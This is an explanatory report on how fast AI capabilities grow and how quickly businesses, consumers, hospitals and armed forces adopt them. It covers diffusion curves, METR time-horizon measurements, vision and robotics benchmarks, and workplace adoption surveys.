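# How the Speed and Risks of AI Differ Between Military, Commercial and Civilian Uses

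## The three domains and the steps from a model to its effects

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work for which people need perception, language or judgement, such as reading an X-ray, answering a customer or writing a computer program. A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, and sell them to consumers, shops, hospitals, government agencies and armed forces. These buyers adopt the technology at different speeds, and the consequences of its failures also differ, ranging from a refund to a death.

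A domain is an area of use with its own buyers, rules and consequences of error. In commercial use, firms and consumers choose a product in a market, as when a retailer puts a chatbot on its website. Civilian use, in the narrow sense, is non-military use in which mistakes can injure people or deprive them of their rights. The main cases are medicine, driving and public services. Military use is any use by armed forces, from office software to targeting and weapons.

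The domain depends on what the software does, so one organisation can belong to more than one. A private hospital's use of software is commercial when the software writes advertisements and civilian when it picks out patients for urgent treatment, where a mistake can kill. A robotaxi company has paying customers, but pedestrians who never chose its product share the risk. An army's chatbot for drafting memos has more in common with an insurer's chatbot than with a missile, although the army has military secrets to protect.

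### Why one model can serve a shop, a hospital and an army

Economists use the term general-purpose technology for inventions such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021), a study of how electricity changed armed forces, lists three features of these technologies on which economists largely agree. First, they keep improving for a long time. Second, they become pervasive, meaning that many industries use them for many different purposes. Screws meet only half of this definition, because every industry uses them but only to fasten things. Third, they have strong complementarities, meaning that most of the benefit arrives when other technologies and working methods change around them. For example, factories that only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy, and the large gains came once each machine had its own motor.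 Every general-purpose technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses, but not every dual-use technology is general-purpose. Aircraft engines, for instance, serve airlines and air forces but have few other uses.

Researchers disagreed in 2023 about whether AI belongs in this class. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou and colleagues (2023) argued that large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce language, met all three tests. Part of their evidence was an estimate of what the models could do across the economy. *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2023) objected that the models were not a single recognisable technology, that most economic activities made little use of them, and that they depended on specialised chips and labour which few organisations had.

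The objection about use is weaker now. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), which draws on a survey of nearly 14,000 American workers, found that in more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five uses generative AI, which produces text, images or code. According to *AI and the Economy* (2026), all three conditions are met. AI still depends on scarce chips and skills, but this limits who can build a frontier model more than who can use one.

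One model can serve such different customers because much of their work consists of the same tasks, such as summarising a file, answering a question from a manual or finding a fault in a program. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes progress in AI methods as a "ladder of generality". Each rung makes it easier for a programmer to get a computer to do a new task. With machine learning, programmers no longer had to write out the rules for every task, but they still needed training examples. Large language models then made something like a translation program fairly trivial to build.

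The US military has access to families of models that consumers also use on their phones. On August 31, 2026, ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). But the military does not necessarily adopt these models on the same timetable as consumers. According to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, the Pentagon added the OpenAI product to a list of tools for unclassified work only after months of security testing.

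### Invention, innovation, adoption, diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor name the steps between a model and its effects using terms from the study of earlier technologies. Invention is the development of new AI methods, which improve capability, meaning what a model can do in tests. Innovation is the development of applications, which are products that use a model for a particular job. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use an application. Diffusion is the broader spread of use through a population, often with changes to how organisations work and sometimes to norms and laws.

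A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, uses lawyers as an example. A new version of a language model is an invention, and a better legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation. Adoption is one firm's decision to sign up for the tool, and diffusion is persuading large numbers of firms to do so.

Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, gives each stage its own measure, and the essay describes what slows each of them.

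| Stage | Typical measure | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Benchmarks, or standard tests of models | Computing power, cost, researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Innovation | Trials in which professionals try a product on realistic work | Errors that appear only in real use; know-how that nobody has written down |
| Adoption | Surveys of who uses AI and how often | Habit, time to learn, worries about privacy |
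| Diffusion | Economic statistics such as productivity | Reorganisation of work, regulation, slow institutions |

The claim that AI is moving fast can therefore be true of one row and false of another. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player after a few hours. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which supplied better data. Narayanan and Kapoor say this process took more than two decades. Safety limited how much each round could expand on the one before.

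A test score can also overstate how well a product works in use. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which usually means the doctor already suspected an infection.

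Adoption can lag even where a product is easy to reach and mistakes do little harm. OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, to ChatGPT. Almost a year later, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 follow-up. The capability alone had led to little use, but use jumped when the application changed and GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically.

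In practice, innovation and diffusion form a loop, because what users learn feeds back into products. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. Ding and Dafoe fill part of that gap with the history of electrification. Electricity took many decades to spread through the branches of armed forces, which relied on the civilian economy for engineers and equipment. Russia's military pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but the country's weak electrical industry kept it from exploiting electrification as Britain did.

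Such precedents may not fully apply to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the guide that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems. They still expect slow change, arguing that many bottlenecks lie outside the technology and that better technical design does not remove them. That argument is stronger for hospital work, which is subject to licensing rules, than for work done entirely on a computer, which faces fewer outside bottlenecks.

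### The curve of diffusion

The use of a new technology usually grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a ceiling. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted this S-shape to the spread of hybrid seed among American farmers with the logistic function:

p(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here p(t) is the share of the population that uses the technology at time t, measured in years. K is the ceiling, the share at which the spread stops. The midpoint t0 is when use reaches half of K, and r is the growth rate per year, which sets how steep the curve is. The constant e is about 2.718.

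The formula can be used to calculate how long use takes to grow from 10% to 90% of its final level, which covers most of the spread. When use is at 10%, p equals 0.1K, so the bracket must equal 10 and the exponential term 9. This happens at t = t0 − (ln 9)/r, where ln is the natural logarithm. When use is at 90%, the exponential term is 1/9 and t = t0 + (ln 9)/r. The growth from 10% to 90% therefore takes 2(ln 9)/r, or about 4.4/r, which is 8.8 years when r is 0.5 a year and 2.2 years when r is 2 a year.

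The same invention can spread faster, and further, in some places than in others. Griliches reported in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960) that some parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn acreage with hybrids by 1936, while some parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that level only after 1948. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the acreage in most of the Corn Belt, but had levelled off at roughly 30% to 60% in the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota. Breeders had to develop a separate strain for each locality, much as AI developers must build a separate application for each job. Breeders went first where they expected the most profit, and farmers switched faster where the gain was larger. Profit will explain less about how hospitals and armies adopt AI, because they also have to weigh safety and secrecy.

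Estimates of r for AI vary with what people count. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) fitted the curve to nine annual surveys of companies and got 0.25 for AI of any kind, though the fit was loose. At that rate, adoption would take more than 17 years to rise from 10% to 90%. The same paper gives about 2.1 for the steepest phase of adoption, which would shorten the rise to roughly two years.

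Another difficulty is that nobody knows the ceiling while a technology is still spreading. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of employed US adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. If every worker will eventually use it, these figures imply an r of about 0.28 and a passage of some 15 years. If use will level off at half of all workers, they imply an r of about 0.59 and a passage of seven and a half years. Two points are not enough to show which ceiling is right, and the early part of a logistic curve looks much the same whatever its ceiling.

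### Access, use and reliance

The curve shows how many people use a technology, but not how much each of them uses it. Griliches noticed this problem among the Iowa farmers, almost none of whom planted all their corn with hybrid seed the first time they tried it. According to the FRED Blog, generative AI assisted with only 6.3% of work hours in the same quarter of 2026 when 39.2% of workers had used it in the past week, and workers estimated that it saved 2.2% of work hours. Surveys of companies show a similar gap. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found in *Firm Data on AI* that 69% of firms in four rich countries used AI, while their senior executives used it for an average of an hour and a half a week.

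Access means having permission and the means to use a system, and use means doing so. Reliance begins when people act on the output without redoing the work, or could no longer do the job properly without the system. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 3 million military and civilian workers have access to the Pentagon's portal. An official told Graham (2026) that more than 2 million people used it in a single week (*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That is a high rate of use, but the figure doesn't show whether they were tidying up emails or planning operations. Figures for medicine are ambiguous in the same way. Most American doctors in a survey that the guide cites use AI, but that includes transcribing dictated notes, and only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.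 The survey counts both as use, although an error in the notes and an error in the diagnosis do different amounts of harm.

AI capability poorly predicts how these figures differ between kinds of work. Researchers had predicted from the job's tasks that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but the St. Louis Fed found that 16.8% did. It notes that adoption falls short in occupations that handle sensitive records. Among people who repair computers and office machines, 75.7% used AI, about double the prediction. The popular view of AI as a single race between states leaves little room for such gaps, because it implies that whoever has the best model is ahead everywhere. The remaining questions are which stage is slow in each domain and whether a policy based on the speed of one domain fits the others.

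## How fast AI improves at different kinds of task

Some of the gap between the domains arises during invention, the first stage, before any hospital or army decides what to buy. Models improve quickly at some tasks and slowly at others, and the differences can be hard to predict. Programs outplayed the best humans at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at poker between 2017 and 2019. Researchers need a common unit to compare tasks as different as programming and driving, and the best known is the time a task takes a person.

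### The time horizon

A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The team used 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out one type of file from a list of four names, took a person a few seconds, and some took eight hours or more. Skilled professionals spent 2,529 hours attempting the tasks, and the team set each task's length as the average time of the successful attempts. Each model then tried every task about eight times.

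According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it works alone, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

The horizon comes from fitting a curve to the successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the model's horizon. The slope β sets how sharply p falls as tasks get longer. This is the logistic function that Griliches fitted to hybrid corn, with task length in place of the calendar year. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero, so p is one half. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of failure by e^β, which is about 1.8 at METR's average β of 0.6.

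The same curve gives the horizon for a stricter standard. For p to reach 80%, the expression inside σ must equal ln 4, or about 1.39. With β at 0.6, this means tasks that are 2.3 doublings shorter, or about a fifth as long. A model with a two-hour 50% horizon should therefore succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in their data, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. At 99%, the curve gives tasks about 200 times shorter, or 36 seconds, but that figure is only an extrapolation. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. A business that can discard a bad draft may accept a 50% success rate, but a hospital needs something closer to 99%.

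Success rates vary considerably even among tasks near a model's 50% horizon. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimate that they doubled every 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). Models did worse on "messier" tasks, where feedback was unclear or they had to look for information, than on tidy tasks of the same length, but they improved at about the same rate on both.

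### Nine benchmarks compared in July 2025

In July 2025, METR extended the method to nine existing benchmarks in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* It relied on published scores and ran almost no new experiments. Where a benchmark had only an overall published score, METR assumed β was 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce that score. It also adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

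In software, contest mathematics and science questions, models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer use, in which a model operates programs and websites as an office worker would, were growing at similar rates but were 40 to 100 times shorter. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any domain.

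For videos, length is a poor measure of difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, correctly answered 81.7% of questions about clips of under two minutes and still answered 67.4% correctly for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. A question about a long video may take no more steps to answer than one about a short video.

METR used a different method for the driving figure. Tesla owners and tracking apps record how far a car travels before the driver has to take over. METR converted these distances into minutes, assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, and multiplied the average by ln 2, or about 0.69. If failures come at random, m minutes apart on average, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−t/m), which falls to one half when t = m ln 2. Owners may switch the system on mainly where they expect it to work well, which would make it look more capable than it is. METR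 also thought that Waymo, a robotaxi company, was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo did not publish the data needed for a comparison. The 20-month figure therefore covers only Tesla's system and is based on how often drivers take over, not how often cars crash.

These doubling times look fairly close together, but the gap between them compounds. Suppose that models can now complete one-hour tasks in three kinds of work:

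| Doubling time | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 hours | 64 hours | 512 hours |
| 7 months | 3.3 hours | 10.8 hours | 35 hours |
| 20 months | 1.5 hours | 2.3 hours | 3.5 hours |

In some kinds of work, the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months. At that rate, models that can do tasks that take a person one hour will, three years later, do tasks that take about three months of full-time work. Where the doubling time is 20 months, they will only reach tasks that take about three and a half hours.

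METR called each result noisy, and many of the human times were estimates. One researcher timed himself on 28 mathematics problems, of which he solved 24, and based the times for programming puzzles on how long they had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews. More seriously, benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on, so progress on real work could be slower. The domains also left out most of the skills needed in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Only computer use still had short horizons, and one domain is too little evidence to tell whether weak domains generally catch up.

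### Software horizons since then

AI's progress on software tasks has sped up, although the measured rate depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the test set to 228 tasks. Measured on the new set, the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days on the old set. The new set includes 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but only five of those lengths come from timing people, and the rest are estimates.

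By then models were close to the longest time horizons that METR's tasks could reliably measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) had guessed in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

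METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Relying on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months.

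The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

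Some doublings of an AI's time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for models than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This weakens comparisons between domains, because two domains with the same doubling time may be on different parts of the scale.

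Horizons are also shorter outside the test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap is expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and its human times come from people new to the job, who take longer than experienced staff. In one of METR's checks, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix faults in a program as its maintainers did.

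### Sight

Models that can work through a week of programming still make mistakes about pictures that most people would not make. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter test that required them to answer all four variants correctly four times each.

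If errors were random, a model that was right 98% of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only 72% of the time, and one that was right 96% of the time would do so 52% of the time. The actual scores were higher because the errors cluster on particular questions, so asking again will fix fewer of them than it would if they were random.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions included an image. Longer reasoning also helped far less with images than with text. The test exaggerates this weakness because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one model had got wrong. Individual volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which was lower than the best models' score on a single try.

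Other tests of sight give mixed results. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed answers by cause and attributed 53% to perception and 5% to abstract reasoning. But *FlowBench* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra beat people at judging where objects are after something in a scene has moved. It correctly answered 94.2% of questions about relative position, such as which of two objects is closer, compared with 87.2% for people. On questions that depended on a set distance, it scored 85.6%, compared with 71.3% for people. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so these gaps are only a rough guide. Still, models seem to be good at estimating distances and poor at some kinds of counting and reading, which is a drawback for a car or drone that has to do all of these at once.

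### Robots

Results from late 2026 make it less certain that physical tasks will trail far behind software, which the slow progress of Tesla's software had suggested. Evaluators have begun to put general-purpose language models in control of robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models by having them control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted each task in ten new scenes.

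Scores on real robots are rising fast. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, running each task 30 times. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that average success rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

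Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several benchmarks into an index based on the odds that a system beats a fixed reference model. The best system's odds rose by a factor of 2.4 in the year to August 2026 and by a factor of more than nine in the next three months, so the doubling time fell from nine or ten months to about one. Playground sells robot evaluations, and the faster rate covers only three months. The rate is also not comparable with METR's, which measures task length rather than odds. Over the same three months, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43%. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are slow.

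### Why some tasks improve faster than others

Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A computer can score code by running it against tests, and mathematics by comparing the final answer with the correct one. Developers can therefore score millions of attempts without paying anyone to read them.

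This method is much harder to use where success is vague or slow to appear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives choosing a new research direction as an example. METR's November update included tasks of this sort. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are still improving, though. On the design task, METR rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Two ratings a year apart are not enough to show whether judgement improves more slowly than coding or started improving later.

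Before reinforcement learning begins, a model learns from examples. The web contains vast amounts of text, code and worked mathematics, but few records of where an office worker clicks or how firmly a hand grips a cup. This may partly explain why computer use lagged. On OSWorld, a benchmark in which models operate ordinary desktop programs, more than 75% of a sample of 550 failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the model had planned the right steps. But clicking cannot be the full explanation, as METR notes, because models also did badly on WebArena, where they could read the underlying structure of the web page.

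A sufficiently accurate simulator can make up for missing examples. A computer can reproduce chess exactly, which is why self-play was enough for AlphaZero. A simulated kitchen only approximates a real one, so what a robot learns there may fail when a real cloth folds unexpectedly. 量子位 notes that robot models tend to do well at grasping and placing objects, but succeed much less often with tools, soft materials and complicated contact. Such contact is also hard to simulate.

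How often a system can practise in the real world depends on the consequences of failure. A developer can delete a failed program, but a car that fails in traffic may kill someone. METR runs about 1,000 attempts at software tasks to measure one model, which in theory takes about a day. XDOF's six robot stations can run 480 trials a day, and people then have to label the failed grasps and collisions.

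Fast progress in checkable work can also speed up further AI progress, since much of AI research is programming. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines this effect at one company. According to Newsroom America, METR concluded that AI might be doubling the speed of progress there, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

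These causes are all features of tasks, and every domain contains a mixture of tasks. An army can test a repair to its logistics software in seconds, but it can't tell whether a campaign plan is sound until the campaign is under way. A hospital can check a billing code quickly, but it may wait months to see the result of a treatment. AI is therefore likely to improve unevenly within each domain as well as between domains.

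### Do abilities rise together?

There is also evidence that models improve at many kinds of task at once. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale, which works only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Kwa and colleagues found that models tended to succeed and fail at the same tasks within their own set. The average correlation between models was about 0.73, where 1 would mean their successes and failures matched exactly. The sudden gains in robotics are also consistent with this, since general-purpose language models now hold the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of systems designed for robots.

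A common factor does not imply a common timetable, however. Suppose that one general ability, θ, lies behind every score, and that the score in domain d is

s = σ(a(θ − b))

where b is the level of ability at which a model gets half the tasks in that domain right, and a is how steeply the score rises around that level. Both differ from domain to domain. If θ grows steadily, every score goes up, but a domain with a high b starts late and a domain with a low a climbs slowly. Computer use in 2025 looked like the first case and Tesla's driving like the second. One factor could thus account for both the shared rise and the long gaps.

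Some results do not fit a single factor. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides human visual perception into 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall, came first outright in 11, but Qwen-3.8-Max led in five and Seed-Evolving in two. The correlation may also be partly a product of how researchers choose benchmarks. An index can include only tasks that someone has found a way to score, and developers find those tasks the easiest to train on.

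Real work is a harder test of what such an index can predict. Epoch AI gave six models, including the two at the top of its index, tasks from its own staff's jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. The index is a good guide to which model is stronger, and it gives some reason to expect scores in nursing or driving to rise as well. But it can't be used to predict when they will rise, which would take several years of measurements from those jobs.

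## How businesses and consumers take up AI

A model can be worth using even if it is worse than a good employee. Consumers can try a new one within minutes of its release, often for free, and a poor answer usually wastes only a little of their time. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of American adults polled by Elon University in May 2026 had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. About half of adults without jobs had done so. Businesses get access just as quickly, but many more people have to agree before a business makes money from AI.

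### From release to profit

AI adoption moves from access to individual trial, then to approval by the firm, redesign of work and finally a measurable gain. Developers control access, because they can hold a model back, restrict it to certain customers or charge a high price. Individuals then decide whether trying it is worth their time. Employers can forbid its use or block the website, but staff sometimes start using AI before their employer adopts it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, such as marketing, between November 2025 and January 2026. In 23% of firms, workers used it for their own tasks.

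Managers, lawyers, security staff and whoever controls the budget decide whether to approve a firm's use of AI. Firms often hesitate to expand that use where errors could cause legal, safety or reputational problems, according to a briefing guide by Brookings (2026). In an annual survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, one in five participants said that running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). Developers often charge by the token, a short piece of text, and the number of tokens used has grown faster than the price per token has fallen.

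Staff may also ignore a tool their firm has approved. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, 49% of US employees said in August 2026 that their organisation had introduced AI, but only 32% used it at work a few times a week or more. In organisations with AI, employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported its use were 1.7 times as likely to use it that often. Some of this difference may arise because managers encourage AI where it already works well.

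Firms can also drop AI projects they have started. In June 2025, the research firm Gartner forecast that by the end of 2027 firms would cancel more than 40% of their projects with AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps (cited in PPC Land, *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption*).

Department heads and their staff can block the redesign of work by keeping the old procedure. In a McKinsey survey, nearly three quarters of "high performers" had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of other organisations. High performers credited AI with at least 5% of their operating profit and described its value as significant. They made up only 6% of the sample, or 92 participants. Successful companies may also have more money and talent to spare for redesign.

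Even a firm that does all this may see no extra profit, because competitors can buy the same tools and cut their prices, so the benefit goes to customers. In *How AI adoption varies across industrial sectors and impacts firm competitiveness*, a study for the Peterson Institute for International Economics, Hufbauer and Zhang discuss how different rates of adoption affect prices, quality and delivery times, and therefore how individual firms fare. A firm might adopt AI only to avoid losing customers, in which case its accounts would show little change.

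### Why the surveys give such different figures

The best-known surveys measure different stages of AI adoption. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) describes a representative survey in which American businesses report whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025, the question covered only AI used to produce goods or services, which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. It now covers any business function. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, found that the share of businesses reporting AI use rose from 10% in September 2025 to 17.3% in November. Most of that increase probably came from the new wording.

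Under the same survey wording, AI use has since grown, reaching 25.0% of US establishments by December 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That was 2.3 percentage points more than businesses had predicted six months earlier, and 28.2% expect to use it within the next six months.

| Survey | Who answers | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, late 2026 | A representative sample of US businesses | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 25.0% |
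| Gallup, August 2026 | US employees aged 18 and over | Use at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | The same employees | Daily use at work | 16% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, May–June 2026 | 1,719 people in companies and other organisations, many of them senior | Any contribution of AI to operating profit | 37% |

The Census Bureau counts businesses and Gallup counts people, which makes a large difference because most firms are small. Suppose a town has nine shops with 10 employees each and one factory with 210. If only the factory uses AI, 10% of the firms use it, but 70% of the workers are employed by a firm that does. The real gap is smaller but has the same cause. In the Census working paper, 18% of firms use AI, and those firms employ 32% of workers.

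The surveys also cover different time periods. Someone who asked a chatbot for help three times last year counts toward Gallup's 53%, but may not have used AI in the two weeks that the Census Bureau asks about. Regular use is lower but growing quickly, with daily use rising by more than half in a year. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reported that 45% of employees used AI at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2025, and 10% used it daily.

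McKinsey's sample leans towards large companies. Of the participants the survey sorts by size, 595 worked for organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion and 1,035 for smaller ones. Nearly nine in ten participants said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function, a far higher share than in the Census survey. The 37% figure, which measures a later step, barely changed from 2025 to 2026, although the share of organisations expanding AI across the whole enterprise rose from 38% to 44%.

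A bank could therefore count as a user in the Census survey, have half its staff counted in Gallup's 53%, and tell McKinsey that AI had added nothing to profit. The Federal Reserve (2026) also attributes most of the variation between adoption surveys to whom they sample and whether they count firms or people. It adds that some respondents know less than others about what happens in their firm and some may exaggerate because AI is fashionable.

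These explanations don't resolve every conflict. Nine in ten of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. That is hard to reconcile with 37% of a different sample reporting a gain in profit, even though the questions also differed. Both results depend on managers' judgement of what would have happened without AI, which few firms measure. Payment records avoid this problem, but they show only purchases, and only by businesses whose payments the compiler can see. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service as of September 2026.

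### Which sectors and firms go first

In early May 2026, the Census Bureau found that 19.8% of firms nationally used AI. The share was 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. In the December data, AI use was above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's figures for daily use by employees follow a similar order, at 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services. The other seven industries ranged from 8% to 17%.

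According to Hufbauer and Zhang, the earliest adopters are firms with highly paid, highly skilled workers. One reason may be that these workers work mostly with text, data and code. Another is that their time costs more. A subscription that saves two hours of work a week saves a law firm $200 if its lawyer costs $100 an hour, but saves a shop only $30 if its assistant costs $15. Griliches found a similar pattern with hybrid corn, which farmers adopted sooner where it was more profitable.

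The St. Louis Fed's survey of workers found that AI use is lowest in personal services and manual work. Some of that work involves care or safety, and fear of liability may limit AI use there. But occupation explains only part of the difference between people. In most occupations that use generative AI, fewer than half of the workers use it, so people with nearly the same job often make different choices.

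Factories were slow to adopt AI. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a mandatory survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants and found that 22.8% used any AI in 2021. The figure predates ChatGPT, and it would be far lower if it accounted for how much each plant used AI. Obstacles included cost and the lack of a suitable use.

Large firms are also more likely than small ones to use AI. In spring 2026, 37% of American firms with at least 250 employees used it, but fewer than 20% of those with four or fewer did. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that small and medium-sized firms lagged in every European country it examined. A large firm can spread the cost of legal review and new software over thousands of employees, while many small firms say in surveys that AI is "not applicable" to their business. The gap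 is widening for agents. Among organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, the share expanding their use of agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, but among smaller ones it stayed at 22%.

The difference between small and large firms may be smaller for individual use of AI than for official adoption. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* found that use was "remarkably consistent across firm size". Firms also seem to underreport their employees' use. If 16% of employees use AI daily and are spread evenly across firms, the chance that a firm with n employees has at least one daily user is 1 − 0.84ⁿ. That is about 50% for a firm of four and practically 100% for a firm of 250, well above the shares of firms that report using AI. In reality, users cluster in certain industries, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap among large firms.

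Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes an index of how people use them. According to the Brookings briefing guide, use per person rises strongly with a country's income. Within the United States, use is higher in places that specialise in technology, finance or other knowledge work. People in countries with low adoption use the models more for coding and more often hand over whole tasks, while people in countries with high adoption use them for a wider range of work and more often have the models assist them.

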